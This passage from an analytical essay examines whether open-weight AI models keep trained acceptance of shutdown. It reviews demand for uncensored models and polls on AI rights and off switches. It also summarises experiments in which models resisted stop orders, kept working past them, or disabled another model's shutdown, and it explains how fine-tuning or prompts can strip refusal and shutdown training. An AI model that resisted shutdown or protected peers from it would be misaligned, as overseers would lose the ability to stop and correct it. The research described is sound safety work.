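A post could make up to three demands, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Most of these demands concern what OpenAI owed its customers. A fifth of the posts asked for autonomy for users, meaning the freedom to stay with a chosen model.

Wu had no category for demands that a model be able to refuse retirement or shutdown. Such demands would most naturally have gone under rights and welfare or a small category for other demands. Together these two categories account for at most 13.6% of the posts that demanded anything. The share demanding that a model be able to refuse is probably far lower, since the rights category also covers the dignity of users and respect for their relationships with AI. The estimate is rough because the 6,270 accounts averaged about ten posts each, so a few very active ones could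 shift the percentages. Wu had also so far checked the reliability of the coding only for the reasons people gave, on 200 posts, and not for their demands.

The most common reason given for keeping GPT-4o was trust and the continuity of a relationship, cited in 37% of the posts that gave a reason. An earlier study of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), found a similar mix of affection and practical need. About 27% of those posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

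The word "kill" suggests that some protesters thought of retirement as a death, and people who think that might come to support a model that defends itself. But OpenAI reversed its first decision to withdraw GPT-4o because users objected, without any resistance from the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. A company could find it hard to withdraw such a model even if the model fully accepted shutdown. Still, OpenAI did retire GPT-4o six months after that reversal, when the protests were at their height.

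The demand for long-term preservation comes closest to what crypto promoters were selling. If OpenAI released GPT-4o's weights, people could run it on their own machines and the company could never fully withdraw it. But each user could still stop their own copy at any time, and only 976 posts included a demand of this kind.

### Models with their refusals removed

People who want a more obedient model can already get one. Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon. Other people then modify the weights to remove the refusals, producing what users call uncensored models.

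10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 producers published 3,471 original uncensored models. Other users and some of the producers put out 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on an ordinary computer. But these counts measure supply rather than demand. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them converts all kinds of models, of which only 6% are uncensored.

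Downloads are a closer measure of demand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. It used a different definition from 10a Labs, so the two counts don't show a trend. Downloads were uneven across models. The tenth most popular model had about 2.56 million, so the top ten together had at least 25 million, or 14% of the total.

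Even so, 179 million downloads do not mean anywhere near 179 million people, because one person may download several versions and an automatic program may fetch the same file every time it starts. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models in general, also reports how much text people process with each model, because download counts alone don't show which models they use.

The applications people build with uncensored models are better evidence of why they want them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents made up 16% each. The researchers judged 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and said the rest could serve good or bad purposes. One family of models, Dolphin, powered 30% of the applications, mainly for convenience, since a popular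 program for running models at home offers it by default.

Some customers also pay for AI that does what they ask. Venice.ai, an AI service with its own crypto token, commissioned a version of Dolphin that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. It charges $0.20 per million tokens of input text for an uncensored model. These payments are much clearer evidence of a preference than the price of an agent token, because the customer gets no coin to resell.

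People who choose a chatbot that never refuses want a model that does what its user says. Such a chatbot would disappoint someone who wanted AI to have a will of its own, since refusing is the main way a chatbot could show one. These users have also taken control from the developer for themselves, and they would presumably be annoyed if the model ignored their order to stop.

This doesn't prove that nobody wants a model that resists shutdown, because 10a Labs searched for models with their refusals removed. If a model had been trained to resist shutdown, the search would have found it only by accident. The downloads do show that many people will use modified weights against a developer's wishes when the change gives them something they want.

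### What the public says about AI rights and off switches

Researchers can ask about the remaining wish more directly in surveys, though respondents don't have to spend money to back their answers. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reported results from AIMS, a nationally representative US survey that the Sentience Institute ran in 2021 and 2023. In it, 37.7% of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. More directly relevant to corrigibility, 45.2% thought it wrong to reprogram a sentient AI without its consent, compared with 29.7% for AI in general.

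Those are large minorities, and they are the best evidence that the intrinsic view appeals to people outside crypto. Someone who thinks it is wrong to reprogram an AI without its consent has a reason to object to a model that accepts retraining from its developer. But that person may think people should hold back voluntarily, as they should with a helpless animal, without wanting the AI to be able to resist them. Majorities in the same survey also supported bans on some advanced AI, so people can care how a sentient AI is treated and still want nobody to build one. The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), so opinion may have changed since.

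Support drops when rights would give an AI more independence. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. Respondents were asked to imagine an AI that they were confident had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. Both groups mostly agreed that such an AI should be held responsible for its actions, and more agreed than disagreed that it deserved protections such as respect. They gave the least support to autonomy, civil and political rights, and "computing rights" such as maintenance, access to energy and self-development. Even so, 49% of the public and 35% of the researchers supported computing rights.

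Respondents judged access to energy together with software updates, so the 49% can't be read as support for refusing shutdown, even though access to energy sounds rather like a right to stay switched on. Most of them also thought the AI they were judging didn't exist yet. The median member of the public put the chance that any current system had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. And 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

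Participants in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) rejected two rights that matter a great deal to a crypto agent, the right to life and the right to hold assets, more firmly than any others they considered. The only right they favoured on balance was protection from cruel treatment. They answered before ChatGPT existed, and might feel differently about a chatbot they now talk to every day.

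Polls about the off switch itself are much more one-sided. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 and found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 6% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Among voters aged 18 to 34, who are probably more like the buyers of agent tokens, 74% agreed.

The wording encouraged agreement, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one included no drawbacks and left out who would control the off switch. Many of the institute's other questions were a harder test because respondents had to choose between two policies. The respondents also came from online panels that people volunteer to join. A different wording and sample would probably still show majority agreement, though the 86% could include people who trust themselves, but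 not OpenAI, with an off switch.

A better poll would have separate questions on whether the user, the developer and the government should each be able to stop a model, and another on whether the model should ever be able to refuse all three. People who had bought agent tokens would answer the same questions, since the general public may not resemble them. In the institute's poll, about 60 people (6%) disagreed, and nobody asked them why. Some may want AI to be free, while others may think a guaranteed switch is impossible or fear what a government would do with it.

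## How well trained shutdown acceptance survives in open-weight models

Most people want AI agents to have an off switch, but when no operator or host can halt an agent, the switch works only if the model still accepts shutdown. That depends on how its developers trained it and on any changes others have since made to its weights.

### How a model learns to stop

After its first round of training, a language model has only learned to continue text, and an order to stop is more text to continue. Developers then train it on people's preferences. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the usual method. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score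 higher, without letting it change too much.

Suppose a user tells an agent to stop while it is tidying a spreadsheet. In one response the agent stops at once, and in the other it finishes the column first. If the reward model scores these responses 2 and 0, the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first is e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 88%. If people nearly always prefer stopping, training pushes the scores further apart, and the language model learns to stop more often. It learns this habit from examples, so it may stop reliably in familiar situations but less reliably in new ones.

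Training can also teach an agent things about stopping that its developers didn't intend. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes removing training runs of varying length because the point at which a run ended gave the program clues about its task. In many video games, for example, a run ends when the player loses. An agent rewarded for finishing jobs could similarly learn that runs cut short score badly.

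Some developers also train models on written principles, such as not undermining human oversight, by having a model grade answers against them. That training changes the weights, whereas Automaton's constitution is only text that the model reads at run time.

Text of that kind can still have a large effect. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, on 76 written scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, evade monitoring or do something similar. With no change to its weights, a version with 30 billion parameters proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.7% of its answers when a short addition to the prompt urged it to finish its task without interruption, and in 2.8% when the addition told it to be open and accept being overridden.

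Hoscilowicz also tested the base version of that model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and got 60% and 25%. The later training therefore made the model more responsive to instructions in both directions, which is different from making it more willing to be stopped. Another model scored these written answers, and shutdown was only one of six topics, but the instruction-trained model's gap of nearly 80 points is too large for scoring errors to explain.

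### Training a model not to care when it stops

A model that has learned to stop when asked may also have learned to seek high scores, and it can often score higher by running longer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training models to have no preference about when they shut down. He and his colleagues tried this on language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026).

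In one of their training questions, the model can shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis worth 5 or 3 points, or after 100,000 steps and deliver one worth 9 or 7. An ordinary reward would favour the 9. Theirs divides each score by the best score available for that running time, so the 5 and the 9 both count as 1, and running for longer earns nothing extra. It then multiplies the result by

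λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the round, n is how often the model has already chosen this running time, and k is how many running times there are to choose from.

With λ = 0.9, a model that always does its best work and chooses the long run in each of four rounds earns 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, a total of 3.70. If it alternates between short and long, it earns about 4.11. But the model sees each round as if it were the first, so it can't alternate on purpose. Its best option is to choose the running time at random and work equally hard either way.

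The first language-model results, published in April 2026, turned out to depend partly on the order of the options. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, corrected on 7 October 2026, reports new experiments on four open-weight models. The test questions let a model accept lower scores to delay its shutdown. In one, it could spend time on a script that made a late shutdown more likely. This would lower its score whenever shutdown came (from 3 points to 1 if early, from 9 to 7 if late), but raise its average score from 5.1 to 5.5 because it would probably run for longer. A model that didn't care when it was shut down would not spend time on the script.

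| Share of answers that paid to put off shutdown | No extra training | Trained with an ordinary reward | Trained to be indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% |

The new reward made all four models less willing to put off shutdown than the ordinary reward did. The difference was larger, at 17 to 27 points, when they had little to gain from a later shutdown. The models hadn't just become erratic, since they still took the action at least 95% of the time when it improved their work. But even the best model gave something up to delay shutdown in about two thirds of its answers. The test also used multiple-choice questions about an imaginary shutdown, which is very different from stopping an agent in the middle of a job.

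Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that solutions of this type reduce performance too much. The trained models scored at least 0.99 out of 1 for usefulness, but that measure only compares their work with the best available for the running time they chose. In the training example, a model that picks its running time at random averages 7 points, while one that always picks the long run gets 9. Thornley and his co-authors expect this loss to disappear in jobs where the agent can't choose how long it runs, but they haven't tested this yet.

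Another proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), would convert almost any goal into one that accepts correction by having the system act on the reward it would expect if it could block changes without penalty. So far Hudson has tried this on language models only through prompts, which doesn't show whether the disposition would last in the weights.

### Palisade's experiment and what it showed

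The best-known test of shutdown behaviour comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. According to Thorstad, the researchers had thirteen models fetch and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

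OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. All three were closed models, available only through their makers' services. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

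Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models might simply have been confused, because the user had asked them both to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down. The team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the wording (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*). Their standard was stricter than Palisade's. They counted a model as complying only if its next action was to fetch the next problem, so even saving its answers first was a failure.

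| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The two clearest versions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. When the shutdown order came after the maths was finished, all three models obeyed it without special instructions. In many of the failures, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

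These results make a survival instinct an unlikely explanation of this experiment, since a model with a strong drive to keep running would probably not accept being wiped just because the prompt was better worded. But one critic commenting on the post argued that confusion didn't explain the behavior either. In the critic's view, the models had inferred that being shut down would stop them finishing, and acted on that. The critic added that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal, and that developers can't write an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers replied that a goal the model carries from one job to the next is importantly different from a goal set by the prompt, which a higher-priority instruction in the prompt can overrule.

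The researcher seems to be right about the experiment, and the critic about the longer term. But neither pointed out that if a sentence in the prompt determines whether an open-weight model accepts shutdown, anyone who downloads the model can leave that sentence out without retraining anything, because they write the whole prompt.

Thorstad also objects that nothing harmful was at stake in Palisade's task, that one task is a narrow basis for a general claim, and that most of the remaining problem lay with Grok 4 once the prompt asked for compliance. Later experiments address the single-task objection, and one line of work also removes the conflict with an assigned goal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested, including the open-weight models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes acted to protect itself or another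 model from shutdown. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing a task, yet in 99.7% of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another model it had worked well with.

The models may have been copying how people in stories and offices treat a good colleague, rather than showing solidarity with other machines. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated the experiment with five of the models and found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. Context also affects how often a model protects itself. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, GPT-4o did so in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 43% when the scenario mentioned another model.

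### How open-weight models compare

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026), which appeared in October 2026, is the broadest test so far. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming work and tracked what the model did next. It tested seven models on 150 tasks and sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

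The stop request could be a trick, so the researchers gave the models a tool to check whether a trusted operator had signed the request. They also ran a smaller set of tests without the tool. In a third experiment, they hid fake stop requests in files the agent had to read, and the right response was to keep working.

| Model | Weights | Failed to stop, command-line tasks, with check | Failed to stop, real developer sessions, with check | Failed to stop, command-line tasks, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
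|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Closed | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | Closed | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

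When the models had a tool to verify the shutdown request, the three open-weight models failed to stop in about 8% of the command-line tests on average, and the four closed models in less than 0.5%. Without the tool, the averages were about 28% and 10%, and Fable 5 did worse than DeepSeek. The open-weight models therefore lag behind on shutdown, but partly because they distrust the request. Qwen most often said that the request looked suspicious. When it used the tool and got confirmation, it failed to stop less than 2% of the time, but it chose when to check, so the tool may not be the reason for the low rate.

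Qwen's suspicion is also useful, because an agent that controls money and reads posts from strangers should not shut down just because a stranger tells it to. Qwen never fell for a fake request, while Gemini usually did. A model needs some way of recognising the people entitled to shut it down if it is to stop only for them.

Some failures had causes other than suspicion. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the request. The model often gave priority to the task or to submitting finished work. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which is closer to a clerical error.

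A smaller test of 19 models used one blunt order to stop and no signature check. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, ignored the order in 78% of tasks. But Sonnet 5, a closed model from Anthropic, ignored it in 44%, while GLM-5.2, from another open-weight family, always stopped. Publishing the weights evidently doesn't make a model worse at stopping. Until someone retrains the model, how well it stops depends on how its developer trained it.

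Biyani and colleagues measured only whether a model stopped when asked, so a model that talked its user out of ever asking would have got a perfect score. Open models also lag behind closed ones in general ability, by an amount of time that depends on the task and shrinks or grows with each release. That lag mostly determines how long people must wait before they can download and retrain a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

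### Deliberate removal and accidental erosion

Nobody in these experiments had tried to remove a model's acceptance of shutdown. Almost all the evidence on removal concerns another trained behaviour, refusing harmful requests.

Refusals don't last long once the weights are public. Removing them must be inexpensive and easy, since Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models. These models clearly keep much of their ability, since people build working applications on them and some customers pay to use them. Hoscilowicz calls refusal training in open-weight models fragile and treats preventing its removal as an unsolved problem.

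Removal can also be undone. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) took five models whose weights the researchers had edited to suppress refusals, and trained them further on data that included some refusals. Refusals could return even though the edit was still there. A model's habits seem to depend heavily on its most recent training, whether that training removes a behaviour or restores it. If the same is true of shutdown, someone who inherits a derivative with a bad habit may be able to correct it, provided they have the weights and know about the habit.

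Safety training can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove it. The title of a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues says that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to!" For example, someone might train a model on company documents and end up with one that refuses less.

Sometimes the damage goes well beyond lost refusals. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated this with GPT-4o and twelve open-weight models. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the open-weight models did so consistently, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. It appeared late in training, after the model had learned the task, so stopping sooner could often prevent it. Unintended damage is therefore a risk, but far from inevitable. Its concentration in larger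 models is worrying because open-weight models are becoming more capable.

The table from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* provides a rare direct measurement of how training affects shutdown behavior. After training with the ordinary reward, Qwen's share of answers that paid to delay shutdown rose from 80.5% to 87.0% and Granite's from 81.4% to 86.1%, while the other two models barely changed. The training wasn't intended to make the models resist shutdown, but it gave higher scores for later shutdowns, which many ordinary jobs don't. A trading agent would be closer to this case if its owner trained it on total profit, because it can earn more by running longer. The increases were also small compared with the effect of changing Qwen3's prompt in Hoscilowicz's experiment.

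### How far the evidence on refusals carries over

Developers use similar training to make a model refuse requests and accept shutdown, after it has learned most of what it knows. Both behaviors are tendencies to choose one response over another that the model could equally well produce. If people can cheaply train away refusals without ruining a model, they can probably do the same with its acceptance of shutdown. This is an inference, because the studies of uncensored models counted refusals and did not test whether the models still stopped when told to.

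There is also good reason to expect shutdown acceptance to survive the removal of refusals. A model that refuses is not doing what its user asks, so removing refusals usually makes it more obedient, and an obedient model should stop when its user tells it to. An uncensored model could therefore accept shutdown as well as the original, or better.

In Hoscilowicz's tests, the 30-billion-parameter model refused to answer in about 20% of scenarios on safety grounds when the prompt told it to accept being overridden, so refusals may account for some of its good behaviour. If it hadn't refused, it might have gone along with some of the scenarios that invited it to evade control. But a smaller Qwen3 model showed similarly little bad behaviour (4.2%) while refusing only 5.6% of the time, so a model can behave well in these scenarios without refusing much.

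The raw version of the model gives a rough idea of what a complete loss of the later training would mean. Even when told to accept being overridden, it proposed evasion or something similar in 25% of its usable answers, compared with 2.8% after training, though most of its answers were still acceptable. Qwen3's developers published this raw version too, so anyone who wants a model without the later training can start there instead of removing it.

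### Why filtering protects missing knowledge better than a habit

Some researchers have tried to make open-weight models hard to retrain. One approach adjusts the weights so that further training either fails to change a given behaviour or damages the model's other abilities. In principle, this could protect any behaviour the model already has, including shutdown acceptance, but it would also hinder the harmless retraining that makes open-weight models useful. Hoscilowicz considers it a deterrent at best, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat such defences.

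Another idea is to encrypt a model so that people can run it but can't change it. Methods for computing with encrypted numbers exist, but Hoscilowicz notes that they are still orders of magnitude too slow for large models. Developers can also keep the weights private and offer the model only over the internet. This works reasonably well, but the model is then closed.

The most promising approach for open weights is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The researchers claimed state-of-the-art resistance to tampering for a version that combined this filter with two other safeguards.

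Filtering training data works for knowledge because an attacker has to put back what was removed. If a model has never read how to make a certain poison, training it to stop refusing won't help. The attacker has to find the information and train the model on it. The protection is incomplete, because an attacker who has a textbook can paste it into the prompt instead.

Shutdown acceptance is the opposite case, because the developer wants the model to have a trait and keep it. A model that has lost this trait can ignore an order to stop by continuing its task, which requires no new knowledge and which any useful agent can do. Filtering the training data can't remove that ability, because it doesn't come from any particular set of documents.

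A developer could still filter out stories about computers that resist being switched off from the training data. This might make the model less likely to resist at first, because it would have fewer examples to imitate. But someone could train it to resist later, and a model that had read very little about shutdown might also be worse at recognising an order to stop.

Filtering could do more to limit what a model is able to do when it resists. A model that couldn't copy itself to another server or change system settings would be easier to stop, whatever its disposition. But these are ordinary system administration skills, and removing them would make an agent much less useful for programming.

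Even if the weights could be locked perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whose orders the model should obey. If it stopped for the developer, one company would hold a kill switch for every copy in the world, which many people who choose open weights want to avoid. If it stopped for whoever ran it, it would ignore the baker and obey his nephew, who has deliberately given up his control. In Biyani and colleagues' test, the instructions named the trusted operator, but anyone who downloads a model can write any name there, or none.

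## What each reading implies for how long shutdown acceptance lasts

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what other people do with them. How long the model keeps accepting shutdown then depends largely on what those people want from it, so it matters whether the buyers of agent tokens were speculating, protecting their money or hoping to see an AI go free.

### Which copy of the model

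How long shutdown acceptance lasts also depends on which copy of the model is considered. Released weights don't change, so a model downloaded today and run in 2040 will accept shutdown exactly as readily as it does now. The typical deployed copy may be less likely to accept it, because people retrain models for their own purposes. The least compliant copy that anyone runs may be far less likely to accept it, because it takes only one person to make such a copy.

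Suppose people are running 10,000 copies of a model. Of these, 9,900 have unchanged weights and stop 99% of the time when told to by someone entitled to stop them. Owners have retrained another 99 on their own documents, and these stop 90% of the time. Somebody has trained the last copy never to stop. On average the copies stop 98.9% of the time, almost as often as on the day of release. A baker choosing an agent to order flour should care about that average, but someone worried about an agent spreading across the internet should care about the copy that never stops.

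The typical copy seems to be fairly close to the original. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. Many of those modifications have nothing to do with shutdown. *The ATOM Report* puts downloads of about 1,500 prominent open models at over 3 billion between November 2023 and March 2026. The 179 million downloads of uncensored models equal about 6% of that, though the two counts cover different models and periods.

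### If buyers were speculating

A trader who only wants to resell a token has no reason to care whether an agent's defiant personality comes from its weights or its prompt, and writing a prompt is much less work than changing the weights. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes kits that make running a crypto agent almost as simple as installing an app, including a ready-made Eliza agent that launches memecoins and runs publicity campaigns for them. Some wallets have a built-in agent and require no engineering from the user.

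One builder's story suggests how much a prompt can change an AI agent. *I Helped Build an AI That Can Die*, an undated guest post credited to Claude on the website Theravadin, describes turning a coding assistant into a trading agent that has to earn its rent. Finding and removing phrases such as "wait for approval" from the assistant's instructions took hours. The model was not retrained, but its new prompt said that it was conscious and mortal and should not wait for permission. The builder was to receive 20% of the profits and could delete the agent at any time with one command.

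The post omits the sums of money and gives no way to check the story, so it is only an anecdote. But it illustrates that waiting for approval and accepting shutdown are separate habits. An agent can stop asking permission for each trade and still halt when its owner tells it to. A prompt about mortality might well make a model less willing to stop, given how strongly Qwen3 responded to a few sentences urging it to finish its task. The next owner could undo that by rewriting the prompt, because the prompt would leave the trained weights unchanged.

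If speculation is the main motive, the effort put into real resistance should follow token prices. A promoter who owns a tenth of an agent's tokens might expect the story of a model trained to resist shutdown to raise their price by 2%. Retraining would cost him $2,000 in time and computing. He would gain $20,000 if the tokens were worth $10 million in total, but only $200 if they were worth $100,000. He would break even at $1 million, and most of the application tokens that Xia and colleagues examined were worth less than that. Even in a boom, he would do better to spend an afternoon writing a prompt that makes the agent sound defiant, as long as buyers can't tell the difference.

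Competition might eventually push promoters to build agents that really resist shutdown, since such an agent could stand out if every agent claims to be free. A promoter could livestream it ignoring his orders to stop. But he could stage the same scene by prompting an agent to refuse, and viewers couldn't tell the difference from the video.

That could change if the agent ran inside a trusted execution environment with its prompt published. Buyers could then see that the prompt didn't tell the model to resist shutdown, so any refusal would have to come from its weights. Yu and colleagues have good reasons for wanting better proof of autonomy, but such proof could create a market for real resistance, which doesn't exist while everyone can fake it.

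I doubt the market for agents that cannot be shut down would be large. A promoter usually wants to keep control of the agent that his own tokens depend on. GOAT's price recovered after Andy Ayrey confirmed that he controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, so buyers have not insisted on an agent that nobody controls.

However, the removal of refusals suggests that low token prices are a limited guide to how long shutdown acceptance will last. 10a Labs found that producers released about 89 original uncensored models a month until a free tool automated the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. By then, agent tokens had lost most of their value. People wanted models without refusals because they were useful, and they would presumably remove shutdown acceptance too if they found a use for a model without it.

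Few such uses come to mind, since most people who run an agent want to be able to stop it. The most likely is an agent that ignores orders from strangers, and training this behavior badly could make the model ignore its owner too.

### If buyers wanted protection from the operator

A buyer who fears a dishonest operator has no reason to tamper with the model. The danger is that nobody entitled to shut the model down will be left, even though it would still accept shutdown.

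Suppose 40 depositors share a stop switch that takes 21 votes to use. Each year, a tenth of those who still have their keys lose them, die or forget about the agent. After six years about 21 are left, just enough if every one of them votes. After seven there are about 19, and nobody can use the switch. If only three quarters of the remaining depositors vote, they lose the power to stop the agent after four years, even though its weights haven't changed.

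Training an agent to resist fake orders makes this worse in one respect. Once the people with authority over the agent are gone, it will also ignore a well-meaning outsider who notices that it is buying worthless coins. The outsider can only ask the host to shut it down or wait for the agent to run out of money.

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call an agent without an owner "feral". Their paper is speculative design, meaning they invent a plausible future object to think through its consequences, and it reports no actual feral agents. They describe an agent becoming feral when its owner dies, loses the key, or is a DAO whose members have stopped participating. The blockchain doesn't record the change, so the agent carries on as before. Over the years, its behaviour could drift as its memory grows and new models replace old ones, with nobody checking it.

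In their account, such an agent freezes instead of dying when it can't pay for its next transaction, and anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. That is true of a program stored on a blockchain, but an agent can't be revived if its host has scrapped the processor that held the only copy of its wallet's key. For now, ownerless agents also seem more likely to run out of money than to support themselves. All thirteen descendants of the original Spore.fun agent had died within five months, even though developers were looking after them.

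Hu and Fangting invented a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. If the heir doesn't claim the agent, verified people vote for a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common body. Hu and Fangting then attack their own rules. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. The heir to a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. In their last attack, the agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, sets up a false human heir and inherits itself. They concede that the standard would bind only those who chose to follow it.

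Other agents might be designed to outlive their owners. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine agents that carry out a dead person's wishes indefinitely. Only a method that the person agreed to while alive can end such an agent, such as a joint decision by descendants, a court's confirmation or a community vote. The agent can spend only what its savings earn, so it need never run out of money. This too is speculative design, and Botao Amber Hu co-wrote both papers, as well as the interview study and the study of Spore.fun, so they aren't independent evidence that such agents are coming.

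Hu and Long built a website where real people draft instructions for such an agent, though it never activates one. Their early observations offer a little evidence of what people want from unstoppable AI when they have no token to sell. One participant asked for an agent that would keep their social media photos looking good forever. Another, from a family that honours its ancestors, wanted descendants to be able to send the agent money, which it would spend to keep itself running. Both wanted the agent to keep obeying them after they died, and neither asked for it to be free. Preventing living people from overruling it was a way to keep it obedient to them.

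Lawyers call this the problem of the dead hand. Courts long ago limited how far the dead can control property, because circumstances change and the dead can't be consulted. Hu and Long recognise that their agent would bring the problem back, since nobody could change instructions that had begun to harm the living. Such an agent could accept shutdown faithfully and still be impossible to stop in practice, if it would obey only descendants and none were ever born.

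### If a few people want free agents

Someone who wants AI to be free for its own sake has a reason to change a model's weights and publish the result. Even if such people are very rare, there may be enough of them to produce one modified version that resists shutdown.

Suppose 2,000 people have the skill to train and release a model that resists shutdown, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so over the next few years. Both numbers are invented. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does it is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. That leaves an 86% chance of at least one such model, and on average there would be two.

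The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Number of builders | Each has a 0.01% chance | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of builders is the easier of the two to estimate. The number of known producers of uncensored models rose from roughly 640 before the free tool appeared to 1,055, and 61% of the 1,055 had published only one. So 2,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude for people who could retrain a model and might bother to. The 0.1% is much harder to defend. People who remove refusals mostly want an obedient model, so most of the 1,055 probably have no interest in a disobedient one. But a prankster might release one, or a safety researcher who wants others to study it.

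The assumption that builders act independently is the weakest, because they read the same forums, use the same tools and follow the same fashions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the idea never catches on, and a 50% chance that it does and each builder has a 0.2% chance of releasing a resistant model. The average chance per builder is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one release falls from 86% to 49%. If the idea has only a 10% chance of catching on, but each builder then has a 1% chance of releasing a resistant model, the chance of at least one release is about 10%. The average number of releases is two in all three cases. So when builders influence one another, the most likely outcome is either no resistant derivatives or several.

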